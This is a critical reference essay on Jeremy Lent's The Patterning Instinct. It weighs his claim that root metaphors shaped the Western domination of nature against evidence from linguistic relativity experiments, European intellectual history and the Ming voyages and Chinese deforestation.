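# Jeremy Lent's The Patterning Instinct and the cultural roots of the domination of nature

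## How Lent says metaphors shape what a culture values

*The Patterning Instinct: A Cultural History of Humanity's Search for Meaning* (Prometheus Books, 2017) is Jeremy Lent's book on how cultures have made sense of the world and the human place in it, and how that has affected the rest of nature. Lent came to the subject from business. He has an English degree from Cambridge and an MBA from Chicago, according to New Society Publishers. According to IAI's *Jeremy Lent*, in 1996 he founded NextCard, the first company to let people apply for a credit card online and get an answer in real time. He took the company public, left it to look after his first wife when she fell seriously ill, and then saw it collapse. He told Fabian, in *The Next Civilization, with Jeremy Lent*, that these losses made him ask what would be worth doing next and then, more generally, where people's ideas of meaning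 come from.

In the foreword, the physicist and systems thinker Fritjof Capra describes Lent as following the human search for meaning "through the lens of modern cognitive science". Blanks reports asking Lent about his intended readers in a *Journal of Big History* review, also titled *The Patterning Instinct*. Lent wrote less for academics than for educated lay readers, perhaps with an activist bent, who find themselves caught between monotheism and scientific reductionism, the view that the parts of a thing fully explain the whole.

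The thesis is short. "Culture shapes values, and those values shape history," writes Lent (2019), in *Excerpt from The Patterning Instinct*, which reprints the book's introduction. He calls his method cognitive history, meaning history that looks for causes partly in how cultures structure thought, and not in material conditions alone. The argument itself runs through a long narrative. Broken into five premises, in a reconstruction that is this reference's own and not Lent's, it goes as follows:

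1. People think through metaphors that they learn from their culture.
2. The metaphors a culture shares shape its values.
3. The dominant Western metaphors separate humans from nature and license humans to dominate it.
4. The resulting values, and not only material causes, help explain European conquest and the ecological crisis.
5. A sustainable future therefore needs different root metaphors.

Premises 3 and 4 are claims about history, and premise 5 is no better supported than they are. Premises 1 and 2 are claims about how minds work, so psychological evidence is relevant to them.

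### From pattern-finding to values

Lent starts with the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. It has more connections than any other part of the brain, and one of its main functions is finding patterns in input from the senses, emotions and memory: what is new, what recurs and what goes together. Lent calls the resulting drive to find patterns and give them meaning the patterning instinct. He defends the word "instinct" with evidence from infants. At nine months, babies can pick out the sound patterns of their native language, and by twelve months they have learned to ignore sounds that language does not use. Nobody teaches them to do this, and without the ability they could not learn a culture. Lent grants that chimpanzees, dolphins and parrots have some of the same capacities, but says that those of humans differ in magnitude and scope.

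To explain which patterns people find, Lent draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson. According to Ellis's summary in *‘The Patterning Instinct’ by Jeremy Lent*, their theory holds that meaning begins in the body. Infants form simple schemas that tie active experience to symbols, and people later use metaphor to extend those schemas to things they cannot touch. Lent gives examples that hardly anyone notices are metaphors: high is better than low, light is better than dark, and a life is a journey along a path.

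Lent connects metaphors to values through what he calls root metaphors, comparisons so basic to a culture that its members take them for fact. In *Q & A With Jeremy Lent*, he told Handel that hunter-gatherers saw nature as a "giving parent" and early farmers saw it as a hierarchy of gods, while modern societies inherited the ideas of nature as a machine and as something to conquer. These metaphors imply different conduct, because people have obligations to a parent that they don't have to a machine. Lent argues that people who grow up with such a metaphor absorb its implications as facts about how they ought to live.

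In Lent's account of farming, a change in how people lived shaped their metaphors. Nomads gain nothing by owning more than they can carry, but settled people can accumulate land and stores, which led to inequality and chiefs. People who prostrated themselves before a chief and flattered him then did the same before their gods. Lent claims that thought also shapes the environment, in what Blanks calls a perpetual feedback loop. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *This Take on Humanity's Future Might Blow Your Mindset*, a sympathetic summary, adds that for Lent inherited patterns strongly influence thought without determining it.

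This position is sensible but hard to test. If causes run in both directions, we would expect to find domineering metaphors in domineering societies whichever came first. Lent also describes a case that is awkward for his view. The people who thought of nature as a giving parent wiped out large animals wherever they arrived. By his figures, 23 of 24 kinds disappeared in Australia, 33 of 45 genera in North America and 46 of 58 in South America. His explanation is that the extinctions took many generations and that nobody alive at the time could have seen them happening. That is plausible, but it means that a gentle metaphor did not protect the animals, and that the damage depended more on hunting power and ignorance than on values.

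### The evidence from compass directions

Lent's tenth chapter, on the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, offers the most testable support for premise 1. The strong form of the hypothesis, named after the linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf, is that language determines thought. Lent defends only the weak form, that a language inclines its speakers to think in certain ways but does not determine what they think. His example, which Ellis finds persuasive, is an Australian Aboriginal language whose speakers use compass directions where English speakers would use left, right, front and back.

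Guugu Yimithirr is a language of this kind. Its speakers live at Hopevale, near Cooktown in far north Queensland. Haviland (1998), in *Guugu Yimithirr Cardinal Directions*, describes their heavy use of four roots similar in meaning to north, south, east and west. In examples from Levinson (1997), *Language and Cognition*, a speaker asks someone to "move a bit east", turns the knob of a camping stove west, and, when facing north with a picture book, describes the elephant behind the tree as north of the tree. Such a speaker always has to know where north is. Levinson took ten men to spots in the bush with restricted views and asked them to point to places far out of sight, some hundreds of kilometres away. Over 120 trials they were off by 13.9 degrees on average, and they usually answered within a couple of seconds.

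To test whether the habit persists when nobody is talking, Levinson turned people around. Suppose a man facing north looks at a card with a red chip on the left, which is west, and a blue chip on the right. He then walks into a second room, faces south, and has to pick out the same card from two. If he goes by left and right, which Levinson calls the relative answer, he picks the card with the red chip on his left, now east. If he goes by compass, the absolute answer, he picks the card with the red chip still to the west, now his right. In a second task, people rebuilt a row of toy figures from memory. In a third, they memorised an unfinished path and chose one of three cards to complete it. One card was correct by relative thinking and another by absolute thinking. Levinson ran all three tasks with older men at Hopevale and with Dutch speakers.

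| Task | Hopevale, absolute to relative | Dutch, absolute to relative |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a card (choices) | 27 to 7 | 1 to 44 |
| Rebuilding a row of figures (people) | 9 to 6 | 2 to 13 |
| Completing a path (choices) | 24 to 11 | 3 to 42 |

The two groups differ clearly on every task, although the Hopevale result for the row of figures is no better than an even split. Levinson acknowledges that each task had only 12 to 15 Hopevale men, that some of them could probably guess what interested the experimenter, and that the Dutch were younger and had more schooling. The Hopevale men also spoke English, and Levinson suspects that they could use both ways of remembering. Levinson answers the suggestion that a way of thinking might have produced the language by arguing that a whole community could hardly come to share a private habit of memory except through speech and gesture.

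Li and Gleitman (2002), in *Turning the tables*, doubted this. Their main target was a related set of experiments with speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. Researchers had tested the Tzeltal speakers outdoors on a hillside, near a large building, and the Dutch in a laboratory. To test whether the surroundings made the difference, Li and Gleitman gave the row-of-animals task to English-speaking students at the University of Pennsylvania in different settings. In a bare room with the blinds down, nearly everyone gave the relative answer. With the blinds up and the library in view, or out on the grass, about half gave the absolute one. Then they put a small toy of two kissing ducks on each table. Students answered like the Dutch when the ducks stayed to their right, and like the Tzeltal speakers when the ducks stayed to the south.

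Rats in mazes and infants on their mothers' laps also switch strategy according to the landmarks around them, though neither has language. Li and Gleitman also pointed out that the instruction "make it the same" is ambiguous. People may resolve it by guessing what a member of their community would usually mean, in which case language affects how they interpret the instruction, not how they think about space. The communities that favoured absolute answers had less schooling and were more isolated, so language was not the only difference between the groups.

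In reply, Levinson, Kita and colleagues (2002) argued in *Returning the tables* that the most plausible reading of the cross-cultural results is still that different languages induce different ways of coding space. They said Li and Gleitman had missed a distinction between frames of reference. A student who points the animals toward the ducks may be thinking "toward the ducks", an ordinary English description that doesn't involve compass directions. When the ducks are to the south, the row also faces south, so the experiment can't show whether the student was thinking of the ducks or of south.

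That reply is strong, and the Hopevale study has a further advantage over the hillside one. Levinson ran it indoors, in two rooms that were mirror images of each other down to the furniture, and gave the instructions in English. Both conditions should have pushed the men toward using left and right, but most of their choices in the card and path tasks did not follow left and right. Schooling and age remain possible explanations. Gentner (2013) still called this line of research controversial, and tested deaf children who had grown up without any conventional language. They did worse on a spatial task than hearing children of matched ability, which suggests that having spatial language helps, but not that different spatial languages lead to different thoughts.

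The weak hypothesis holds up reasonably well against this evidence. A pair of toy ducks can change how a student solves the puzzle, so language plainly does not fix how people think, but Lent never said that it did. The experiments make it credible that a community's speech can train its members' attention. However, they address little of Lent's argument, because remembering that a chip lay to the west involves neither a metaphor nor a value. They do not show whether calling nature a machine makes anyone care less about a forest.

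### Metaphor and belief

Gleitman and Papafragou (2013), in *Relations between language and thought*, give a general reason to expect this gap. They argue that language is sketchy compared with the thoughts people use it to convey, so words alone leave much unsettled. Ellis accepts Lent's case about compass directions but makes a similar point against his case about values. Ellis argues that a metaphor is a resource for thinking that makes certain ideas available without obliging anyone to accept them, whereas a belief commits the person who holds it to something being so. Lakoff and Johnson themselves put meaning before belief, but Ellis thinks Lent blurs the two with phrases such as "cognitive structures" and "frames of thought". Most of Lent's historical evidence concerns what people believed, although his thesis is about metaphors.

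Ellis's test case is "nature as resource". Someone who thinks of a forest as a resource may conclude that its owner can cut it all down this year. But a forester who cuts no more than grows back uses the same metaphor, as does a government that sets a fishing quota. People can also combine it with other metaphors, and a resource seen as a gift calls for different treatment from one seen as a right. If the metaphor fits both plunder and conservation, it cannot by itself explain why a society plundered.

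Lent could answer part of this. The forester and the clear-cutter disagree about how much timber to take and when, but if both see forests only as a resource, neither has a reason to spare one that is of no use to anyone. A metaphor can narrow the answers that come to mind without settling the question, which is enough for a weak hypothesis. Lent also explains how metaphor turns into belief, though he does not present it as an explanation. He told Handel that people forget root metaphors are metaphors and "begin to believe them as fact". When he blames the resource metaphor for the destruction, he objects to people seeing nature as "nothing more than" a resource.

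But the words "nothing more than" bring Lent very close to Ellis's rival explanation. Ellis holds that the harm comes from absolutising a belief, which means treating it as the total explanation and considering no alternative except its bare denial. The content of the belief matters much less. The image of God as sole ruler has supported intolerant power but has also symbolised psychological wholeness. Systems theory, which Lent recommends, can also be absolutised. Ellis traces the tendency to the structure of the human brain, in particular to the left prefrontal cortex dominating the right, and so regards it as a problem for everyone, not just one civilisation.

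Ellis says that this accounts for all of Lent's evidence, and more clearly than Lent does. That seems too strong. Equally dogmatic people act differently when their beliefs differ, so a society convinced that rivers are sacred will treat them differently from one convinced that rivers are only channels for moving water. Ellis partly concedes this by allowing that some metaphors may lend themselves to absolutising more than others, because of how a culture has used them. A flaw common to all human brains also cannot explain why one society would treat nature worse than another. Ellis can reply that societies differ less than Lent supposes, and if so, there is little left for root metaphors to explain.

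## How the West came to see nature as a machine to be conquered

Lent traces a sequence of metaphors for nature, from the giving parent to the machine, to answer the historical question of whether Western societies really thought about nature differently from others. Premise 3 holds only if the steps in between show people losing their reasons for restraint.

### From the giving parent to the divine lawgiver

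On Lent's account, foragers lived in a world full of spirits and drew hardly any boundary between it and themselves. According to Cavé's (2018) review of the book, *Is the Western mindset the source of our current ecological and social problems?*, farming brought anxiety because stores could rot, neighbours could steal crops, and families could not simply move on in a bad year. Farmers began to separate home from wilderness and turned to their hierarchy of gods for some control over a threatening world. In this account, fear began to separate people from nature long before any philosopher did.

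Lent also suspects an older source of aggression. According to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he supports the contested theory that speakers of Proto-Indo-European, the reconstructed ancestor of most European and many Indian languages, saw nature and other peoples as enemies to conquer. Part of his evidence is that "regulate" and "correct" come from the Proto-Indo-European root for "king". This evidence is weak, and the theory fits badly with the rest of his account. Lent holds that Indian thinkers continued to see nature as divine, although Sanskrit also descends from Proto-Indo-European. The command to subdue the earth comes from the Hebrew Bible, which was written in a language from a different family.

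For Lent, the decisive step came in Athens in the fourth century BCE, when Plato taught that the visible world is an imperfect copy of a world of unchanging Ideas. Plato held that reason, the immortal part of a person, can reach that other world, but the body gets in the way. Lent made the core of this argument years before the book, in *The Rise of Dualism* (2009), a post on his research blog. In it he quotes the classicist Francis Cornford's summary of Plato, in which the world of the body is "a prison, or a tomb", and follows the idea to Plotinus, who called his own body a "detestable vessel".

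That is a fair reading of some of Plato's dialogues, but Plato did not draw the conclusion about nature that Lent's argument requires. In the *Timaeus*, the cosmos is a living creature with a soul. In the *Critias*, Plato mourns the lost soil of Attica and compares the land to the skeleton of a sick man. Plotinus wrote a treatise against people who despised the material world.

Around the start of the common era, the Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria identified the God of Hebrew scripture with Plato's highest Idea, the Good. Christians inherited this combination, which set soul against body and God apart from the world. Cavé, following Lent, goes too far in writing that the Hebrew conception of God had already left the universe "little more than dead matter". Psalm 148 calls on sea creatures, fruit trees and cattle to praise God, which implies that people who had stopped worshipping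 nature could still think of it as alive.

Two other features of the biblical God support Lent's argument better. God tells the first humans to "subdue" the earth and "have dominion" over its creatures, and he gives laws. Medieval scholars built on the idea of God as lawgiver. In what Lent calls Christian rationalism, God made the universe according to fixed, logical laws and gave humans reason in his own image, so they can understand those laws and thereby glimpse his mind. Thomas Aquinas could therefore recommend studying nature as a way towards God, whereas religious thinkers in the Arab world, as Cavé retells it, eventually declared advocates of natural science heretics. Newton still saw the laws he formulated as evidence of God's handiwork.

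The blog Journeyman Philosopher finds the link between Christianity and science unsurprising, since nearly every European scientist of the time was a Christian, and credits mathematics instead. The two explanations are compatible, because someone who believes that God wrote the world in mathematics has a good reason to learn mathematics. But no step in Christian rationalism implies that people should conquer nature. If nature is God's book, people have a reason to study it, and arguably a reason not to alter it.

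### Bacon and Descartes

The call to conquer nature came from Francis Bacon, the English statesman who drew up a programme for experimental science. Lent, in Resilience's *A House on Shaky Ground* (2017), quotes his appeal to unite against the nature of things, "to storm and occupy her castles and strongholds". In the full sentence, Bacon urges people to make peace rather than cut each other to pieces, and to turn their joint forces on nature. He ranked ambitions in the same spirit, in a passage that the Theopolis Institute discusses. He called seeking power within one's own country vulgar, seeking it for one's country more dignified but still covetous, and seeking it for the whole human race over the universe noblest.

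Bacon himself justified this from scripture, so Lent's link between Genesis and Bacon is solid. Bacon wanted humanity to "recover that right over nature which belongs to it by divine bequest", and *The Gospel of Eve* (Deese, 2017) describes his goal as restoring the dominion that Adam had before the Fall.

Several thinkers helped form the view of nature as a machine. Kepler wrote in 1605 that he aimed to show that the heavens were like clockwork rather than a "divine organism". Descartes went further and said that he saw no difference between the machines that craftsmen build and the bodies that nature composes. Footnotes2Plato's *from substance to creativity or on the modernity that could have been* (2025) points out that he removed purpose from nature. Aristotle had thought that an acorn's purpose was to become an oak, while Descartes saw it only as parts that push other parts.

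Descartes hoped that such knowledge would make people "like masters and possessors of nature". The New Atlantis' *Masters and Possessors of Nature* says he was thinking largely of medicine, because he considered health the foundation of every other good. Bacon likewise wanted to relieve human suffering. But First Things' *Mastering nature* quotes the Christian ethicist Allen Verhey, who objects that people who follow Bacon assume mastery will bring well-being and value nature only for its use to humans. Verhey's objection is close to Lent's, although Verhey writes from within the tradition that Lent blames.

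### Dualism, mechanism, reductionism and conquest

By this point, Lent's story contains four ideas that are easy to confuse. Mind-body dualism is the view that mind or soul is separate from the body, and usually superior to it. Mechanism is the view that natural things work as machines do, without purposes of their own. Reductionism explains wholes by their parts alone. The conquest of nature is more a goal than a theory, and the goal is for people to control nature through knowledge and technology.

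Lent links the separation of mind and body to the domination of nature roughly as follows. If a person's true self is a thinking mind, then the body and everything else that does not think are mere matter. Mindless matter has no purposes to frustrate, so it is a kind of machine. A machine can be understood by taking it apart, and its owner may do what he likes with it.

This describes Descartes quite well, but other people held some of these ideas and not the rest. Cavé reports Lent's finding that Indian thinkers were dualists of a sort but believed animals and plants shared in the divine. The Greeks had made reason the link to God, which excluded animals, whereas in the Vedic tradition people reach the divine by stilling the intellect, so beings without reason aren't excluded. Thomas Hobbes, whom Lent quotes asking "What is the heart, but a spring", was a thorough mechanist who denied that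 immaterial souls exist. Kepler argued that the earth has a soul fourteen years after his remark about clockwork. Bacon wanted to conquer nature but believed that matter had appetites and contained spirits.

Do the Math's *Ditching Dualism #5* is a modern example of materialism used to argue against human supremacy. It attacks dualism because it regards minds as products of physics, and it argues that people invent a separate mind or soul because they want to be an exception to the rules that apply to everything else.

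Lent can reply that dualism and the conquest of nature went together in seventeenth-century Europe, even if neither idea implies the other. That is fair, and it is all premise 3 requires. But it weakens the proposed cure, because if the link is only historical, people could give up dualism and go on clearing forests as before.

Lent distinguishes reductionism as a method from reductionism as a picture of the world. In *Nature Is Not a Machine* (Resilience, 2021), he credits the method with electrical grids, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the internet, but he rejects the belief that nature is nothing more than its parts. In the comments on Journeyman Philosopher, he answered its author's charge that he ranked Western science below Chinese philosophy by writing that he is "a great fan" of science. He wrote that he objects to the metaphors of machine and conquest, and to reductionists such as Richard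 Dawkins and the physicist Steven Weinberg, who turn a practical success into a claim about the universe itself. Dawkins, for example, wrote that life is just bytes of digital information and added, "That is not a metaphor, it is the plain truth."

Lent's main scientific example is weaker. He says the "central dogma" of molecular biology, which he describes as information flowing only from the gene to the rest of the cell, failed when biologists learned that proteins switch genes on and off. Francis Crick's dogma was narrower and ruled out a cell copying a protein's sequence back into DNA, which gene switching doesn't contradict. Biologists also found the switches by taking cells apart, and engineers often build feedback into machines. Lent's better argument is that organisms build and maintain themselves, which a clock does not. Even so, people can recognize that a creature has a purpose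 of its own and still not care about harming it.

### White, Merchant and the question of timing

The medieval historian Lynn White blamed Western ideas for the ecological crisis before Lent did, in "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis," published in *Science* in 1967. He called Christianity, especially in its Western form, the most anthropocentric religion the world had seen. Pagans had believed that each tree or stream had its own guardian spirit, and White argued that Christianity, by destroying that belief, made it possible to exploit nature with indifference. He also gave technology a large part, beginning with the heavy plough of northern Europe. He noted that Greek Christians read the same Bible but developed differently, which suggests that scripture alone did not produce the Western attitude to nature. Lent traces the problem back to Plato and looks for a remedy in systems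 science and Chinese thought, while White looked within Christianity and proposed Francis of Assisi as a patron saint for ecologists.

The usual reply to White, that Genesis can also be read as calling for stewardship, applies to Lent as well. In the second chapter, God puts Adam in the garden "to dress it and to keep it", which sounds like caretaking. Even in the first chapter, right after granting dominion, God gives humans only plants to eat. In *An Argument with a Book*, Blevins (2026) writes as a Christian who accepts a duty of stewardship, and argues that Lent counts the Church's failures but gives it too little credit for universities, science and individual rights. Lent does credit Christian thinkers with preparing the way for science, though he means this partly as a criticism.

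People can use a text in ways its author never meant, so how they read Genesis matters more than what it meant. Jeremy Cohen, a historian who traced the history of the verse about dominion in a 1989 book, found that Jews and Christians before the modern period rarely if ever took it as permission to exploit the environment. If Cohen is right, people had been reading the verse for some two thousand years before Bacon used it this way.

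Carolyn Merchant's *The Death of Nature* (1980) explains this delay better than Lent does. According to Merchant, Europeans still pictured the earth as a nurturing mother into the sixteenth century, and this image restrained how they treated it. Writers since Pliny had condemned mining as digging in a mother's entrails. Between about 1500 and 1700, the image of a machine replaced that of a mother, while mining, trade and early capitalism gave people reasons to want the change. This suggests that a version of the giving parent outlived Plato, Augustine and Aquinas. Dualism then looks more like a stock of ideas that Europeans drew on once they had a use for them than a force that drove them towards conquest.

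According to *The Great Separation and Other Backstories*, a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, the economist Jason Hickel draws on Merchant to make an explicitly economic argument. European elites responded to peasant revolts by enclosing common land, he argues, and the separation of mind from matter served to justify treating land and bodies as things. The post presents Lent's books as a longer backstory to the same events. Lent could accept much of this, since he never claimed that ideas work alone, and a justification can matter a good deal to people who would hesitate without one. But he usually gives metaphors a larger role than providing a justification.

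Merchant also began a long dispute over whether Bacon advocated violence against nature. She argued that he pictured nature as a woman whom the experimenter constrains and interrogates, and she connected this image with the witch trials of his time. Bacon did write that nature reveals itself more readily under the "vexations of art" than when left free, but he did not write that scientists should put nature on the rack. Leibniz, whom Lent counts among the West's dissenters, introduced that image while praising Bacon's method. The historian of science Peter Pesic argued in 1999 that Bacon thought of experiment as wrestling with Proteus, the Greek sea god who changes shape until someone holds him fast, and that the contest implies respect for the opponent. Merchant replied that what matters is the constraint, whether or not Bacon spoke of torture.

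Bacon also said that people can command nature only by obeying it. The case that he saw this command as violent rests mostly on his tone, and Lent doesn't need it. Bacon's references to castles and strongholds are enough to show that he wanted to conquer nature.

### Westerners who do not fit

Lent knows that not everyone in the West thought like Descartes, and calls the exceptions a "moonlight tradition". Blanks lists many of them, including Aristotle, the Stoics, the Epicureans, Leonardo da Vinci, Spinoza, Leibniz, Goethe and the Romantics. Blanks still finds the history "potted", and observes that Lent values several twentieth-century philosophers for resembling the Neo-Confucians.

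Goethe and the Romantics suit Lent's purpose best. Goethe studied plants as living wholes that change form. Wordsworth wrote of a spirit that "rolls through all things", and in his guide to the English Lakes he hoped people would come to treat the district as a sort of national property. In his case, a different view of nature did accompany a wish to protect it.

Lent blames the split between mind and matter for the domination of nature, but several philosophers who did not separate the two still thought humans were entitled to use other creatures. The Stoics believed that divine reason runs through all of nature, and they did not believe in an immaterial soul. Yet Chrysippus, one of their leading thinkers, said that a pig's soul serves as salt, to keep the meat fresh. Spinoza treated mind and body as two aspects of a single substance, which he called God or nature, but he wrote in the *Ethics*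 that people may use animals as they please. Aristotle considered the soul the form of the body, not its prisoner, and still taught that plants exist for animals and animals for humans. Cavé, summarising Lent, says that only the Judeo-Christian tradition ever saw nature as created for mankind, but Aristotle came close to that view independently of Genesis.

Aristotle's influence also makes it harder to say which view was dominant. His works were the core of university teaching in Europe from the thirteenth century to the seventeenth, so educated Europeans learned a philosophy in which living things have purposes of their own. Lent can point out that most of them also believed in an immortal soul, but they did not think animals were machines.

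Ellis also objects that Lent barely mentions Jesus and lets Paul and the church fathers represent Christianity. This omission weakens Lent's charge that Christianity is intolerant, because Jesus taught love of others. It does less to weaken his charge about nature, because Jesus said that God feeds the birds but also told his followers that they were worth more than many sparrows.

The omission of the Pyrrhonists weakens the account more. They were ancient sceptics who doubted positive and negative claims alike, and Ellis notes that later Western philosophers felt obliged to answer them. Some of the arguments to be answered were about animals. Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving Pyrrhonist author, argued that dogs can reason, and in the sixteenth century Montaigne used such arguments to mock human vanity. Descartes named Montaigne in a 1646 letter denying that animals think. Two generations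 before Descartes, then, Montaigne had questioned something very close to the assumption that nothing in nature is sacred, though Cavé, again following Lent, writes that neither religious nor rationalist thinkers ever questioned that assumption.

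## Whether metaphors explain European conquest: the comparison with China

Even if most educated Europeans had thought like Descartes, that would not show that their ideas led anyone to sail overseas. Readers have interpreted premise 4, that Western values help explain conquest and the ecological crisis, in two ways. On the strong reading, ideas shape history more than geography, technology and trade do. On the weak reading, ideas make some actions more likely, but material causes may still explain most of what happened.

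Capra favours the strong reading in his foreword, which Montague quotes in *Beating the system*. Capra contrasts Lent with historians who trace the direction of history to material causes, and credits him with the view that metaphors "forge the values that ultimately drive people's actions". Lent is less consistent. In his introduction he writes of a pattern in Western cognition "that is responsible for its Scientific and Industrial Revolutions", but on the voyages of discovery he says only that the European mind-set was "more predisposed" to use knowledge for power, and the Chinese mind-set to use it for stability.

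Montague, who edits *The Ecologist*, argues against the strong reading. Ellis takes Lent to be making the weaker, more cautious claim, but finds little support even for that. Cavé, who admires the book, attributes to Lent a view close to the strong reading, that the main cause of the Scientific Revolution was cognitive rather than geopolitical or environmental. Blanks, who stresses the feedback loop in Lent's account, objects mainly to the contrast between East and West.

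### The web of life, li and qi

To show that metaphors made a difference, Lent needs a society that had the means to conquer but thought about nature differently, and he chooses China. He told Fabian that Chinese thought never broke cleanly with the hunter-gatherers' sense of connection to nature, and turned it into a picture of the world as a harmonic web of life. In this picture, everything people do has effects throughout heaven and earth, just as a leaf landing on a spider's web makes the whole web tremble, so the sensible aim is to harmonise with nature. Lent cites the *Tao Te Ching*, which he paraphrases as advising people to act like reverent guests.

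Lent finds the most complete version of this view in Neo-Confucianism, a movement of the Song dynasty (960–1279) that combined Confucian, Taoist and Buddhist ideas. Its thinkers explained everything in terms of qi and li. Qi is matter and energy, which constantly change form. Li is the pattern that organises qi, and each pattern belongs to larger ones. In a whirlpool, the water would be the qi and the swirl the li. Neither occurs without the other, so this cosmology has no place for a soul that could leave its body. The Neo-Confucians also wanted people to bring their emotions into harmony with the rest of nature rather than suppress them, and the philosopher Zhang Zai called all things his companions.

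Lent thinks the Neo-Confucian concept of li anticipates systems science. The two do resemble each other, but li was also a moral standard. Zhu Xi, the most influential Neo-Confucian, defined a thing's li as both the reason it is as it is and "a rule to which it should conform", in a translation given by Warp, Weft, and Way. Neo-Confucians applied such rules to the duties of subjects to rulers and wives to husbands, so a world they saw as interconnected could still be hierarchical. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Dai Zhen complained that people in power used li to condemn those beneath them.

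*Confucian Cosmology and Ecological Ethics* recommends this tradition as a resource for people who want to rethink their relationship with nature, and it may well be one. But Premise 4 depends on what effect these ideas had in China when people there believed them.

### Zheng He and Columbus

Lent's main example compares the voyages of Zheng He and Columbus. In 1405 Zheng He, a Ming admiral, led the first of seven expeditions, which by 1433 had reached India, Arabia and East Africa. In 1492 Columbus crossed the Atlantic with three ships and 90 men, according to *Professor's book touches on complicated social development, geography* (2010). Estimates of the Chinese fleet vary, though Cavé's "thousands of ships" is far too high. *Admiral Zheng He's Voyages to the West Oceans* (2014) gives over 300 vessels and 28,000 people for a typical voyage, while Sixth Tone's *The Forgotten Legacy of China's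 Greatest Explorer* (2026) gives 200 ships, some up to 70 metres long. By either estimate, Zheng He had far more power to conquer than Columbus.

In Lent's telling, Zheng He collected curiosities for the emperor and helped foreign states set up embassies in the Chinese capital. The Arawak people of the Caribbean welcomed Columbus as a guest, but he soon reflected that they would make good slaves. Lent concludes that religious absolutism, a sense of dominion over nature and a mission to conquer it shaped how Europeans approached their voyages.

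Wade (2004), in *The Zheng He Voyages*, describes a much less peaceful Zheng He. In 1407 his fleet fought at Old Port in Sumatra and reported killing 5,000 people. That same year, after local forces in Java killed 170 of his men, the Ming court demanded 60,000 Chinese ounces of gold and cited its recent invasion of Vietnam as a warning. In 1411 Zheng He attacked the royal city in Sri Lanka, captured the king and took him to China, and the court chose a replacement. Wade calls this gunboat diplomacy and estimates that perhaps 26,000 of the 28,000 men on some voyages were military. That figure looks too high, because the breakdown he cites counts sailors and clerks along with the troops, but the troops still did more than protect envoys.

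According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Ming Voyages*, the historian Robert Finlay calls the older view that the Ming expeditions were peaceful "seriously skewed". He blames Joseph Needham, the British scholar of Chinese science, on whom Lent also draws. Most Chinese historians disagree. Sun (2020) accepts that the Ming used force to keep international relations "harmonious", but argues that this was fundamentally different from the occupation and oppression that Europeans began half a century later. Wade himself grants that the fleets were meant to control ports and trade routes, not territory.

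Lent is right that Zheng He did not do what Columbus did, but the Yongle emperor, who sent him, did something very similar on land. A fairer comparison would set Columbus beside the Ming generals in Vietnam. The emperor invaded Vietnam in 1406 with an army that the official record puts at 800,000 and a modern historian at about 215,000. He made the country a Chinese province, imposed monopolies on salt, iron and fish, and had 7,600 craftsmen shipped to his capital. The occupation lasted until the Vietnamese drove out his successors' troops in 1428. Ming soldiers had captured Zheng He himself as a boy during a similar conquest of Yunnan, now in China's southwest.

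The same campaign undermines a smaller argument of Lent's, about gunpowder. According to Cavé, Lent says that gunpowder had a negligible impact in China, whereas Europeans immediately used it to dominate others. But Wade cites an estimate that about one in ten of the soldiers who invaded Vietnam carried firearms.

China stopped its voyages while Europeans continued theirs, and this difference most needs explaining. Lent would say that the Chinese valued stability more. Wade gives more specific reasons: Yongle died, the fleets cost a great deal, and civil officials had argued for decades that they were a wasteful project of the palace eunuchs. The officials' disapproval may owe something to Confucian values, which would support Lent's explanation. But Yongle belonged to the same culture and wanted the fleets, so the result depended on who was in charge. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with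 Sources*, a history textbook, points out that no single authority in Europe could have ordered exploration to end. Columbus could try Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

Bacon's and Descartes's metaphors also came too late to have influenced the first conquests. Bacon published his programme for science in 1620, more than a century after Columbus sailed, and Descartes wrote later still. Christian belief is a better candidate. In 1455 Pope Nicholas V authorised the Portuguese king to enslave non-Christians, and from 1513 Spanish captains in the Americas read out a demand that the inhabitants submit to Church and Crown or face war and slavery. These ideas plainly helped people to justify conquest, and may have made it easier to start. But they concern the rights of Christians over unbelievers, and someone could hold them without believing that mind is separate from body or that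 nature is a machine.

### The Grand Canal and the forests

Ellis finds a counterexample in Lent's own book. Two pages before the passage on the European predisposition to power, Lent reports that the Chinese state conscripted an estimated five million peasants to build the Grand Canal, and that half of them died. Ellis argues that this illustrates a mind-set that uses knowledge to gain power over people and the environment. The objection would hold even if the true numbers were several times smaller.

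The canal makes Lent's distinction between using knowledge for stability and using it for power hard to apply. It served stability by moving grain to where the state needed it, but the government conscripted millions of people and redirected water to do this, so it was using knowledge for both purposes at once.

The canal was a single project, but the geographer Yi-Fu Tuan made a similar case about the Chinese landscape as a whole. In a 1968 paper he compared environmental attitudes with behaviour in Europe and China and found that the two often diverged. In a later lecture, *Chinese Attitudes to Nature* (1976), he wrote that forests could once have covered almost half of China's present territory, but by the early twentieth century they covered less than 9 percent. People cleared them for farmland, timber and fuel. Under the Song, the metal industries burned so much charcoal that minting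 the coins of 1080 with charcoal alone would have taken 22,000 medium-sized trees. Officials of the earlier Tang dynasty wrote with ink made from pine soot, and Tuan says that supplying it stripped the Taihang mountains of trees. Buddhists protected the trees around their temples, but they also introduced cremation, which used up timber along the southeast coast.

Hardly any of these people meant to dominate nature. Tuan says the Chinese did not abuse their land out of a belief in human dominion, and he blames a fast-growing population and labour organised on a huge scale. The timing is awkward for Lent's argument, because the Song charcoal burners were contemporaries of the Neo-Confucians. A society can therefore deforest its hills without the metaphors Lent blames, but those metaphors may still have made a difference in Europe by adding to pressures that every large farming society felt.

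Mark Elvin's *The Retreat of the Elephants* (2004) is an environmental history of China covering four thousand years. Elephants once lived as far north as Beijing, but they retreated to a few protected places near the Burmese border as farmers cleared the forests. The Confucian thinker Mencius recalled approvingly that an ancient duke had driven them away "and the world was delighted", a line Mirsky quotes in *Elephants, Never Forget*. In the southwestern province of Guizhou, the Chinese state cut down forests and planted crops to defeat the Miao people who lived there. J. R. McNeill, in a Wilson Quarterly article with the same title as Elvin's book, compares this conquest of both nature and a people to what happened to the Amerindians. He reports Elvin's conclusion that the reverence for nature in countless Chinese texts "did next to nothing to restrain" how people treated it.

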